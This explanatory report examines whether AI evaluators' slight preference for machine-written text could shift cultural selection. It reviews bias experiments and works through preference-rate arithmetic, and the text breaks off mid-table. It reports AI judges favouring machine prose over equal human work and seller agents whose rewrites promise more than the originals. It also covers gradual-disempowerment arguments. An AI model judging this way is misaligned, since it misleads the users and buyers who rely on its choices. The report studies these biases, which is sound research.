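# How small biases in AI evaluators add up to a shift in what culture gets selected

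## The claim and the conditions it needs

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, texts and practices change as people produce, select and copy them. For most of history, people did the selecting, as editors, recruiters, teachers and shoppers. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text, now do some of the selecting by ranking articles, screening job applicants and buying products for users. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture.

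In experiments, these models often favour machine-written material. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that, on average, the models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than human readers did. The claim is that even a slight bias of this kind can change what a culture keeps and copies, provided it operates repeatedly. Nobody needs to intend the change. If AI shopping assistants shift how people write about kettles, they do so through the combined effect of many ordinary purchases.

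The claim is that evaluators with a slight preference for machine-made work can raise its share a good deal over enough rounds. An *evaluator* is a person or AI model that ranks, scores or chooses among works. *Machine-made work* is text or other work that a generative AI model produced or rewrote, and its *share* is the fraction of works on offer that are machine-made. An evaluator's *preference rate*, written b, is the fraction of two-way choices in which it picks the machine-made version, so 0.5 is neutral and a slight preference means b is slightly above 0.5. In each *round*, evaluators choose works, and the chosen works influence what producers offer next.

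### Variation, inheritance and unequal success

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from genes or from culture. The process does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. By the same logic, the mix of articles on a website can change even if the site has unlimited room and accepts every article.

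Articles meet the conditions fairly easily. Some are written by people, some by models and many by both, and they differ in vocabulary, layout and tone. A ranking system puts only a few of them where readers look. Later articles inherit traits from earlier ones because writers imitate what ranked well and developers train new models on the text in circulation.

Job applications clearly vary, and some get applicants shortlisted while others don't, but inheritance is the condition they meet least well. Employers seldom explain their choices, and each applicant sees only a handful of outcomes. Successful letters influence later ones slowly and unreliably, through friends who borrow them, careers advisers who turn them into templates, and word of mouth about what kind of letter gets interviews.

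Product listings are the clearest case, because sellers can watch sales and rewrite their descriptions in response. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests this loop. The researchers had an AI buyer choose among eight items in 200 trials, shuffling the positions each time. They then gave a second model, acting for one seller, its item's features and every competitor's market share from those trials, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buyer without inventing features. *Toolflation* (2026) extends the loop over many rounds. Ten data tools compete on each of two platforms, seller agents rewrite the descriptions, and buyer agents choose from the descriptions alone. The sellers rewrote in most rounds, and their descriptions came to promise more than the vendors' originals had, although the sellers' instructions were neutral.

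The biology is hard to apply to culture because people do not copy a text the way a cell copies DNA. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, models learners as filtering, transforming and recombining what they encounter so that it fits what they have already learned. A seller who admires a winning listing may copy only its opening line. An estimate therefore needs a figure for *carry-over*, the fraction of the next round's supply that producers model on this round's winners. If carry-over is low, most of each round's advantage disappears before the next one starts.

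Transformation can also change a culture without any selection. If many writers pass their drafts through the same model, their texts will become more alike even if every evaluator is neutral. *Technohybridism* (2026) studies language in societies where AI mediates communication. It treats language change as an invisible-hand process, the unintended result of many deliberate acts of communication, and proposes a way to separate the machine's contribution from ordinary change. Anyone who attributes a rising share to evaluators would similarly need to separate their effect from other causes of change.

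### Selection that nobody intends

Darwin thought that breeders changed their breeds mostly without planning to. In *On the Origin of Species* (variorum text at Darwin Online), he describes a breeder who keeps the animals most useful or pleasing to him "without any thought of altering the breed". The breeder can still change it greatly by choosing in each generation among differences too slight for an untrained eye to notice.

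Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, applied the same reasoning to research methods as a human culture. Some laboratories use methods that yield more publications, and these laboratories place more students, who take the methods with them. This can happen without anyone cheating or acting strategically. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Average power for small effects was 0.24 and did not rise between 1960 and 2011, despite decades of appeals for improvement. The lack of improvement fits their account but would also fit inertia, and they call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They therefore added a simulation in which every scientist is honest. Rewarding output still made methods worse, and replication of earlier findings slowed the decline without stopping it.

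*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this more directly. Its agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each condition had ten populations of 20 agents, and each population ran for 25 rounds. In every round, each agent tackled the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units, while in the other mistakes cost nothing but each token, or fragment of text, that the agent wrote cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units, and any agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

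Nobody told the agents the payment rule. They received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have schemed or tried to adapt. Yet in the market that fined errors, accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as average output dropped from 309 tokens to 160. The prompts that survived in that second market included "You are a silent calculator".

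The fall in accuracy is the more instructive result, because the second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Agents that write out less of their working also calculate worse; across all 1,751 agents that completed a task, length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Selecting for shorter working therefore lowered accuracy too. Something similar could happen with cultural works. An evaluator that rewards tidy structure or a fluent, confident tone would raise the share of machine-made work without directly rewarding machine authorship, if models write that way more often than people do.

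The team also ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which two randomly selected agents left each round and random members of the population supplied the prompts for their replacements. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting step itself favours longer and more careful prompts. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from that in the neutral condition, so selection did have an effect. But the neutral populations gained 29 points, compared with 57 in the market that fined errors, and without the neutral condition the whole 57-point rise would have been attributed to selection. Similarly, writers may take up AI because it saves time, and its share of culture will then rise even if no evaluator favours it.

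This experiment used agents' prompts, not cultural works, and tested only one model on one kind of task. Its selection was also harsh. At the opening averages, an agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. An evaluator that picks one version 55 times in 100 applies far weaker pressure. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore give good evidence that selection can work on AI-written text without anyone intending the result, but very little evidence about whether a small bias is enough to do the same.

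### The wider argument about culture

Interest in the question comes largely from a worry about who steers culture. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that culture has stayed at least loosely in line with human interests because it needed people to create it, pass it on and live by it. When AI systems also produce cultural works and choose among them, culture depends less on people and may drift toward whatever spreads best among machines and the people who use them.

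The argument gives a direction and a mechanism, but no estimate of how strong an evaluator's bias would have to be, how much of the selection AI would have to do, or how long the shift would take. The claim about small biases is one narrow version of this argument and has the merit of being falsifiable.

The later paper *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) is named for a process in which AI agents progressively displace the means by which communities produce, select, transmit and contest culture, until cultural evolution no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise what has happened. One component is "selection displacement". As people hand over curation, AI systems increasingly determine which ideas and styles spread, and humans still consume culture but lose their say in what survives.

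Sahoo also proposes a Selection Index. A regulator would measure the share of curation decisions in each channel, such as a news feed or a shop, that have meaningful human oversight, then average the shares, weighting each channel by its reach. A companion Production Index is one minus the share of people's attention that goes to AI-generated content. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, the rate of human overrides that counts as meaningful, and how large a decline triggers a review. Sahoo doesn't give values for these or measure either index for any country or platform.

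Even with the numbers filled in, no step would connect the Selection Index, which tracks who chooses, to the Production Index, which tracks what people end up consuming. Two shops could have the same Selection Index score even if the AI evaluator in one is neutral and the evaluator in the other picks machine-made listings nine times in ten. The preference rate and the carry-over are needed to connect the two indices.

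*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that cultural evolution becomes more worrying once the economy no longer needs human labour, but argues that these paths to disempowerment still depend on AI being misaligned, meaning that its aims or behaviour differ from what people want. This seems right for the small-bias claim, if only in a mild sense, because an assistant that favours one of two equally good listings because a machine wrote it is serving its user slightly badly. A developer who found and removed the bias would block this path to disempowerment, but few people have a reason to look for a bias that barely harms each user.

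Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios count the feedback that reinforces a trend but leave out the feedback that would check it, and so depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection applies here too, because readers may tire of machine prose, sellers may advertise that a person wrote their listings, and platforms may change their rankings. An estimate that leaves out these responses will tend to be too high.

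### An invented marketplace

In a hypothetical online marketplace, 10% of the listings are machine-written and people wrote the rest. When the marketplace's AI evaluator compares a machine-written listing with an otherwise equal human-written one, it picks the machine-written listing 55% of the time, so b = 0.55.

A lean of that size is hard to detect in 100 choices. The human version still wins about 45 of them, and a fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses nearly one time in five. Whether the lean matters depends on the three conditions. If every listing were machine-written, the evaluator would have no human versions to reject. And if sellers ignored the winners when they wrote new listings, the evaluator could favour machine prose for years and its choices would leave the share at 10%.

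An estimate of what happens between those extremes needs the following quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | Fraction of works on offer that are machine-made | 10% |
| Preference rate (b) | Fraction of two-way choices that go to the machine-made version | 0.55 |
| Selection ratio | Fraction of candidates that win | Listings that make a sale, out of all listings |
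| Stages | Separate choices a work must pass within a round | Search ranking, then recommendation, then purchase |
| Carry-over | Fraction of the next supply modelled on the winners | New listings that imitate best-sellers |
| Rounds | Number of cycles, and the time each one takes | How often sellers rewrite |
| Coverage (c) | Fraction of decisions that AI evaluators make or effectively settle | Purchases that an AI agent decides |
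| Feedback | Effects of success on later success and on producers | Sales rankings; sellers who switch to AI writing |
| Opposing forces | Whatever favours human-made work | Buyers who avoid machine prose; platform rules |

The number of rounds matters especially here because the marketplace's machine-written listings start out rare and have only a small advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models competing types of AI that reproduce at different rates, finds that selection may take many human generations under either condition. The model also fits several AI generations into each human one, which shortens the wait in calendar time. Sellers who rewrite their listings every week go through 52 rounds a year, compared with one for a profession that recruits annually.

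## Measuring how strongly AI evaluators prefer machine-made work

The preference rate of 0.55 in the invented marketplace is an assumption. Measuring such a rate requires pairs of texts about the same item in which only the writer differs, such as two descriptions of a kettle, one by its seller and one by a model working from the same facts. The evaluator chooses one text from each of many pairs, and b is the share of valid choices that go to the machine-written text.

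Each pair has to run twice, with the order swapped, because language models often favour an option for its place in the list. Swapping keeps position from helping one kind of text more than the other, but position still pulls the measured rate toward 0.5. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose an evaluator takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine version in 90% of the remaining choices. Half of the position-driven choices land on the machine version by accident, so the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. More generally, if position settles a fraction p of the choices and the evaluator picks the machine version at rate t in the rest, then

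b = 0.5p + (1 − p)t.

The rate t describes the evaluator's taste, but a forecast needs b, because the evaluator still favours one position over another when real listings compete. This holds at least if machine-written and human-written listings come first equally often.

It takes about 780 independent choices to distinguish a b of 0.55 from 0.5 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Two orderings of the same pair are not independent.

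The test also needs people who judge the same pairs without knowing who wrote what. If they too choose the machine version 55% of the time, replacing them with the model doesn't change how often machine work wins, and the model's preference may simply be good judgement.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues ran this test on 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B did both the writing and the choosing. The prompts for choosing imitated requests a user might make of an assistant, such as recommending one product or picking a paper for a literature review.

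The writing models received different material for each kind of item. For products, they received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's description, but not the description itself. For papers, they received the full text without the abstract, plus a word limit, because without one their abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For films, they received only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learned in training. The original and machine-written versions therefore match least closely for films, since two summaries of the same film may emphasise different parts of the plot or get some of it wrong.

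Thirteen research assistants provided the human baseline, with six judging each kind of item. The only machine-written texts they judged were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often the research assistants and the AI evaluators chose the item with the machine-written text. The AI figures are averages across the evaluator models.

| Writer | Item | AI evaluators | People | Difference in points |
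|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | +53 |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| GPT-4 | Film summaries | 70% | 58% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Film summaries | 56% | 57% | −1 |

These preferences are much stronger than the marketplace's. People mostly rejected GPT-4's product descriptions, while every model favoured them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the public counts, matched every published value, and found that individual models chose those descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

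The strength of the preference depends heavily on which model wrote the text and what kind of item it describes. The same group of evaluators chose GPT-4's product copy 89% of the time but GPT-3.5's film summaries 56% of the time, slightly less often than people chose those summaries. A single b for all AI evaluators would hide most of this variation.

The human column is the weakest part of the experiment. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary, and six research assistants can't represent the shoppers, reviewers and film buyers whose decisions a model might take over. The models are also old. This version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023 and all five came out before 2025, so the table is good evidence of a strong preference in that generation but much weaker evidence about the systems people use now.

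### Style, polish and authorship

The texts were not labeled as human or AI work, so Yu (2025), in a letter to the journal titled *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, argued that the models may have responded to regularities of style and not to authorship as such. Yu also suspected that the texts differed in quality. If the human texts were amateur work, a preference for the more polished version would be partly justified and might reflect what communicates well.

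The original team answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put real effort into abstracts. They had added human judges to detect any difference in quality, and they define the bias as how much more strongly the models prefer AI-written text than the humans do. They conceded more on authorship, accepting that the models may be reacting to an "AI style" that makes the product seem better. But they argue that this is still a mistake, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product.

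Yu's point about style matters a good deal to the question of whether models discriminate against humans as a group. It matters less to the make-up of culture, because a preference for the models' usual style has the same effect as a preference for machine authorship until people learn to write in that style. After that, the style would keep spreading, but the preference for it would no longer raise the machine-made share. The point about quality is harder to set aside, because the answer to it depends on those thirteen assistants.

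Later work confirms that style alone can change the score a model gives. *Style over Substance?* (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and rewrote them to sound more confident or more hesitant. All six AI reviewers tested gave the hesitant versions lower scores than the originals, and two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, gave the confident versions higher scores. Such reviewers would favour work by a model that writes confidently by default over work by one that hedges.

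Research on search systems suggests where this preference comes from. Many search systems use neural retrievers, models that fetch the documents closest in meaning to a query. Earlier studies had found that retrievers tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same content. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compared retrievers before and after developers fine-tuned them for search. Before fine-tuning, a retriever called E5-Base strongly favored machine text on one collection of documents and human text on another. The fine-tuned version favored machine text on both, though less strongly than the original version had on the first collection. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also examined whether training causes the preference, using 13 retrievers and 14 datasets,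 partly by fine-tuning unsupervised retrievers on a standard set of search queries. It attributes the preference to training on examples of relevant passages.

If training creates the preference, different training could weaken or reverse it, and a rate measured on one system may not hold for its successor.

### Shared taste and self-preference

A model might favour machine-made text in general, or its own in particular. *Self-preference* is a model's extra preference for its own output, beyond any general preference for machine-made text. The PNAS experiment can separate the two because each of the five models judged texts by all five. This gives 25 preference rates for each kind of item, in a table with writers as rows and selectors as columns.

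Żatuchin fitted a two-way model to these tables. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with b, it is

y(i, j) = μ + g(i) + h(j) + γ·[i = j] + e(i, j).

Here y(i, j) is the rate at which selector j chooses writer i's text over the human text, and μ is the overall average. The term g(i) measures how attractive writer i's text is to all selectors, h(j) measures how far selector j leans toward machine text by any writer, and e(i, j) is the remainder. The bracket equals 1 when writer and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a complete square table, γ is the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty. For products, γ = 0.788 − 0.775 = +0.013.

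To test whether such a difference could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. If models don't favor their own prose, the true arrangement should give a premium similar to the others. Pooled across the three kinds of item, the premium was +0.019 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046), and 17 of the 120 arrangements gave one at least as large. The premium was −0.010 on paper abstracts and +0.054 on films, the noisiest of the three, and neither differed clearly from zero.

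The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true pooled premium of 0.05 (5 points) for a model's own prose, but it could easily have missed one below about 0.04. The gap between the models and the human judges on GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points, depending on the selector. Any preference these models have for their own prose is therefore around a tenth of their shared preference for machine prose, or less.

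Other experiments have found a larger effect. Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using a retrieved passage and a machine-written one, and found an own-model premium of +0.148. But a passage that a model writes for itself tends to repeat the answer it would give anyway, so that design can't distinguish a preference for its own text from a preference for text that agrees with it. Żatuchin also cites studies in which models favoured text by other models in their family by 3 to 12 points. The PNAS data contain only one pair from the same family, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't settle whether models generally have this preference.

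Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The company has a stake in whether all models share the same taste, and the paper discloses this interest. Anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts, which limits how much the interest could have influenced them.

Whether AI evaluators favor only their own model's text or share a taste for machine-written text has a large effect on any forecast. Suppose five models are equally common as writers and as evaluators, and each picks its own text over an equal human text 55% of the time but is neutral toward text by the other four. A machine-written listing's own model then evaluates it only one time in five, so the listing is preferred 51% of the time on average. If all five models share the taste, the rate is 55% whichever model evaluates it, which is five times as far above an even split.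 A shared taste also pushes writers everywhere toward the same features, whereas separate tastes would reward a different style on each platform. Work by Wu and colleagues on AI search engines, which Żatuchin cites, found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences about web content.

Self-preference would matter more if a single model dominated both sides of a market. Hiring could come close to that, since applicants and employers may use the same model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines self-preference in this setting.

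### How unstable the rates are

Position mattered far more in these data than the own-model premium. In the 27 runs that recorded which text came first, one selector chose the first text 11% of the time and another chose it 92% of the time. Position decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items, where the selector chose the same position in both orderings and so picked each text once. When Żatuchin removed those items, the preference rate for a writer-selector pair changed by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.42.

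Position bias can distort the measured preference of an AI evaluator, as Llama's judgements of product descriptions show. On the items that content decided, Llama chose its own descriptions over human ones about 2 percentage points more often than it chose other models' descriptions over human ones. Across all items, it chose its own about 20 points less often. This is because position decided 72% of the items when Llama judged its own text, compared with 26% when it judged the other models' text, which moved the rate for its own text closer to 0.5.

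The correction matters for weak preferences too. If position settles 40% of an evaluator's choices and b is 0.55, the formula gives t = 0.583. A platform that redesigned its evaluator to ignore position would raise b from 0.55 to 0.583 without changing the evaluator's underlying preference.

Repeating a run can also change the result. In three runs judging GPT-4's film summaries, GPT-3.5 chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time and gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, respectively. Most repeats agreed far more closely, with a median spread of about one percentage point, but this 16-point spread, the largest, is three times the gap between a neutral evaluator and the marketplace's evaluator.

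This variation between models and runs limits the benefit of collecting more choices. Żatuchin found that the rates in the product table varied almost four times as much as sampling error predicts, and those in the film table more than seven times. A margin of error calculated from the number of choices alone is therefore too narrow. Żatuchin estimates that a study with five models and 200 choices per combination has a 66% chance of detecting an own-model premium of 0.05. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 would increase that to 85%, and using eight models with the original 200 choices would do about as well. Anyone seeking a better estimate of b for a whole market would likewise do well to test more evaluators and writers before collecting more choices from the same few.

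### When a preference is a correct judgement

If machine-written answers are better, an evaluator should pick them more than half the time. The clearest way to check whether they are better is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. The stronger a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, and this preference was usually correct. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, the chosen solution was correct in about 97% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Llama. On the other two tasks, the figure was between 81% and 89%.

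The same models judged badly when they had made a mistake. When its own solution was wrong and the rival's was right, the largest Qwen model still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. These results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong, so the bad cases are a small part of the total. Letting the evaluators reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the error.

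Even those bad cases need not involve favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem will often fail to recognise the solution, and may be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer as its own. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how readily a judge voted for its own inferior answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with a different model's inferior answer to the same question, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The difference measures the extra credit a judge gives its own mistakes.

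They applied the test to the designs of four earlier studies, and about half of the apparent cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension task, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favour its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time, but after the subtraction the figure was −7.6 points, meaning it judged its own answers slightly more harshly than others'. Gemma 2 9B, tested on open-ended requests, fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points, which is still a substantial bias. Żatuchin reports a similarly mixed result from Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

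These studies have made it less plausible that language models in general strongly prefer their own writing. They are not evidence against a shared preference for machine-written prose, because Roytburg and colleagues subtract one machine-written answer's score from another's, which cancels out any such preference.

Most cultural work has no answer key, so the usual substitute is human opinion, which varies widely between studies of machine writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators compared stories by people and by models, and found the human story more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers with expertise in language technology judged texts from nine languages, and their preferences split evenly. They identified whether a person or a machine had written the text with an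 average accuracy of 87.6%, and leaned toward machine text when they could not tell.

An evaluator that chose the machine version 55% of the time would therefore show a pro-machine bias of 43 percentage points against the first baseline and 5 against the second. The measured bias depends heavily on which people are asked and how good the study's human writers are.

The two figures have different uses. Forecasting the machine-made share requires b itself, because a deserved preference changes what gets chosen as much as an undeserved one. The excess over the human baseline shows how much would change if an AI system took over choices that people now make. Neither figure settles whether a shift would be regrettable, because that depends on which texts deserved to win.

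### What happens when evaluators know the author

All the rates so far come from unlabelled texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (first circulated as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*), Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how authorship labels affect evaluators' choices. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

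| Condition | AI evaluators choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| True labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models were neutral and the people slightly favoured GPT-4, the reverse of what the PNAS experiment found for products. True labels shifted the models' preferences away from machine text much more than they shifted people's. The wording of the labels does not seem to explain this, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar effect, as did a version that credited the text to an award-winning AI.

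The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In an exercise that retells the story in Cockney dialect, the models picked GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. When the published translation had the AI label, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible".

In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions and judged all the models' versions. They chose machine text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% when it was labelled as human. The unlabelled rate is almost exactly the marketplace's b, but here the machine text was competing against a celebrated author in an established translation, which is a harder test than an ordinary product listing.

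Labels can therefore reverse the preference. A platform that told its evaluator which work was machine-made might turn a slight advantage for that work into a large disadvantage, at least for literary writing. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen with descriptions of kettles, where buyers have less reason to care who wrote them.

Removing the label may also no longer hide the author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the best closed models now match purpose-built detectors at telling human from machine prose. If such a model detects machine authorship while ranking unlabelled listings, and penalises it as it would if the text were labelled, the test measures the model's preference for the style minus that penalty. This is only a possibility, because recognising an author on request is a different task from doing so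 unprompted during another task. But it gives a reason to expect that newer models could choose machine-written text less often than the models of 2023 and 2024 did, even if their preference for the style has not changed.

### Peer review, essays and stories

Tests on other kinds of writing have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by human and AI authors on 11 dimensions of creativity without knowing who had written them. They found little difference, except that they gave the AI stories higher marks for authenticity and elaboration. An AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from the human raters' scores on all 11 dimensions. This is close to the pattern in the PNAS study.

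*LLM-REVal* (2025) compared AI-written research papers with matched human-written ones in simulated peer review. Three AI reviewers gave the AI papers win rates 14 to 28 points higher than the human papers', which corresponds to a b between 0.57 and 0.64 if there were no ties. Human annotators then judged the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had favoured the AI paper most strongly. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements (roughly 17) and the AI paper in 33.3% (roughly 10). Chance could easily produce that split, and these were the pairs in which the reviewers were most likely to have gone wrong. This result makes a bias more plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

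Data from actual peer review are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorted papers and reviews by whether they were written with a language model's help. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and only 0.25 for human-written ones. The gap could reflect favouritism, but it could also arise because AI-assisted papers received lower scores on average and AI-assisted reviews tend to give middling scores. Such reviews would raise the scores of weak papers more than those of strong ones, whoever wrote them.

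The lower average matters because matched pairs measure an evaluator's preference between works that are otherwise equal, and works in a real market often are not. If machine-made entries are weaker on the whole, they can keep losing to human ones even when the evaluator slightly favors machine-made work.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the opposite of a pro-machine bias. Human markers gave human-written and AI-written physics essays nearly identical average marks, 66.2 and 66.4. AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower marks in almost every condition, including those without a reference scheme. The format may account for some of the contrast, since marking essays one at a time is a different task from choosing between two product descriptions. Even so, if all language models had a built-in preference for machine-made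 work, it should have shown up in these marks.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* ran shopping experiments on somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* highlights one toilet paper listing from the study, which gained more than 15% market share when AI-written copy replaced the human text. But the rewriting model tailored its copy to the buyer, so the gain combines a preference for machine-written prose with the effect of that tailoring. A preference rate for ordinary machine-written listings should come from text that nobody has tuned to the evaluator.

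### A defensible range for b

Product descriptions gave the highest b. Averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and selector in the PNAS data, b was about 0.78 for products, 0.61 for paper abstracts and 0.63 for films. The simulated peer review implies 0.57 to 0.64, and the two literary experiments gave 0.49 and 0.55. b can't be calculated for the physics essays because the markers scored them one at a time, but the scores leaned towards the human essays.

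For unlabelled text of no particular kind, a range of roughly 0.50 to 0.65 is defensible. The range should include neutrality, at 0.50, because one direct test found no preference and the physics markers favoured human work. An estimate above 0.65 is reasonable only for product copy and similar sales text, and the evidence for it comes mainly from models several generations old. Where evaluators see truthful authorship labels, the literary experiments support 0.30 to 0.40, but those figures may not carry over to shopping.

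The 0.55 assumed for the marketplace is in the lower half of the general range and far below the old figure for products, so it is cautious for a shop that doesn't label its listings. A forecast for that shop should also be run at 0.50 and 0.65, and at 0.40 if the platform tells its evaluator which listings a machine wrote.

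## From a preference to an outcome when few are chosen

A preference rate describes a choice between two works, but most cultural contests have many entrants and few winners. An employer interviews five applicants out of a hundred, and a search page shows ten listings out of thousands. The effect of a given b therefore depends on how high the cutoff is. We can calculate this effect by converting b into a gap between the average scores of machine-made and human-made work, then comparing the fraction of each group that scores above the cutoff.

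### Turning b into a score gap

Suppose for now that every listing in the invented marketplace offers the same kettle at the same price. Any machine-written listing is then otherwise equal to any human-written one, and the evaluator picks the machine-written one 55% of the time. Suppose also that the evaluator chooses by scoring each listing. The scores vary because some sellers write better than others and because the evaluator is not perfectly consistent. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, we can rescale them so that human-written listings average 0 and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Machine-written listings then average d, the *standardised gap*.

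Now draw one listing at random from each group. The difference between two independent scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2. The machine-written listing wins whenever that difference is above zero, so

b = Φ(d/√2), which gives d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(b).

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Any spreadsheet has both functions. For b = 0.55, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126, and multiplying by 1.414 gives d = 0.18.

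A gap of 0.18 is hard to see because the two bell curves overlap almost completely. An average machine-written listing outscores only 57% of the human-written ones. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) gives the usual benchmarks for d as 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (large), but calls them arbitrary and points out that a small effect can have large consequences.

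### How the selection ratio changes the result

Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 listings, 1,000 of them machine-written, and promotes the top 5%, a selection ratio of 0.05. The cut-off score t must leave 5% of all the listings above it:

0.1 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 0.9 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 0.05.

Trial and error gives t = 1.665. A human-written listing exceeds this threshold with probability 1 − Φ(1.665), or 4.8%. A machine-written listing has a 0.178 advantage, so its probability is 1 − Φ(1.487), or 6.8%. About 432 human-written and 68 machine-written listings therefore win, so machine-written listings make up 10% of the entries but about 14% of the winners.

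If the marketplace promotes only the top 1%, the cut-off rises to 2.348, and the chance of promotion falls to 0.94% for a human-written listing and 1.5% for a machine-written one. Machine-written listings then take about 15 of the 100 places. The table repeats the calculation for other selection ratios and for the other preference rates that the evidence supports. When b is 0.50, machine-written listings make up 10% of the winners at every selection ratio.

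| Listings promoted | Machine-written share of winners, b = 0.40 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 7% | 11% | 14% |
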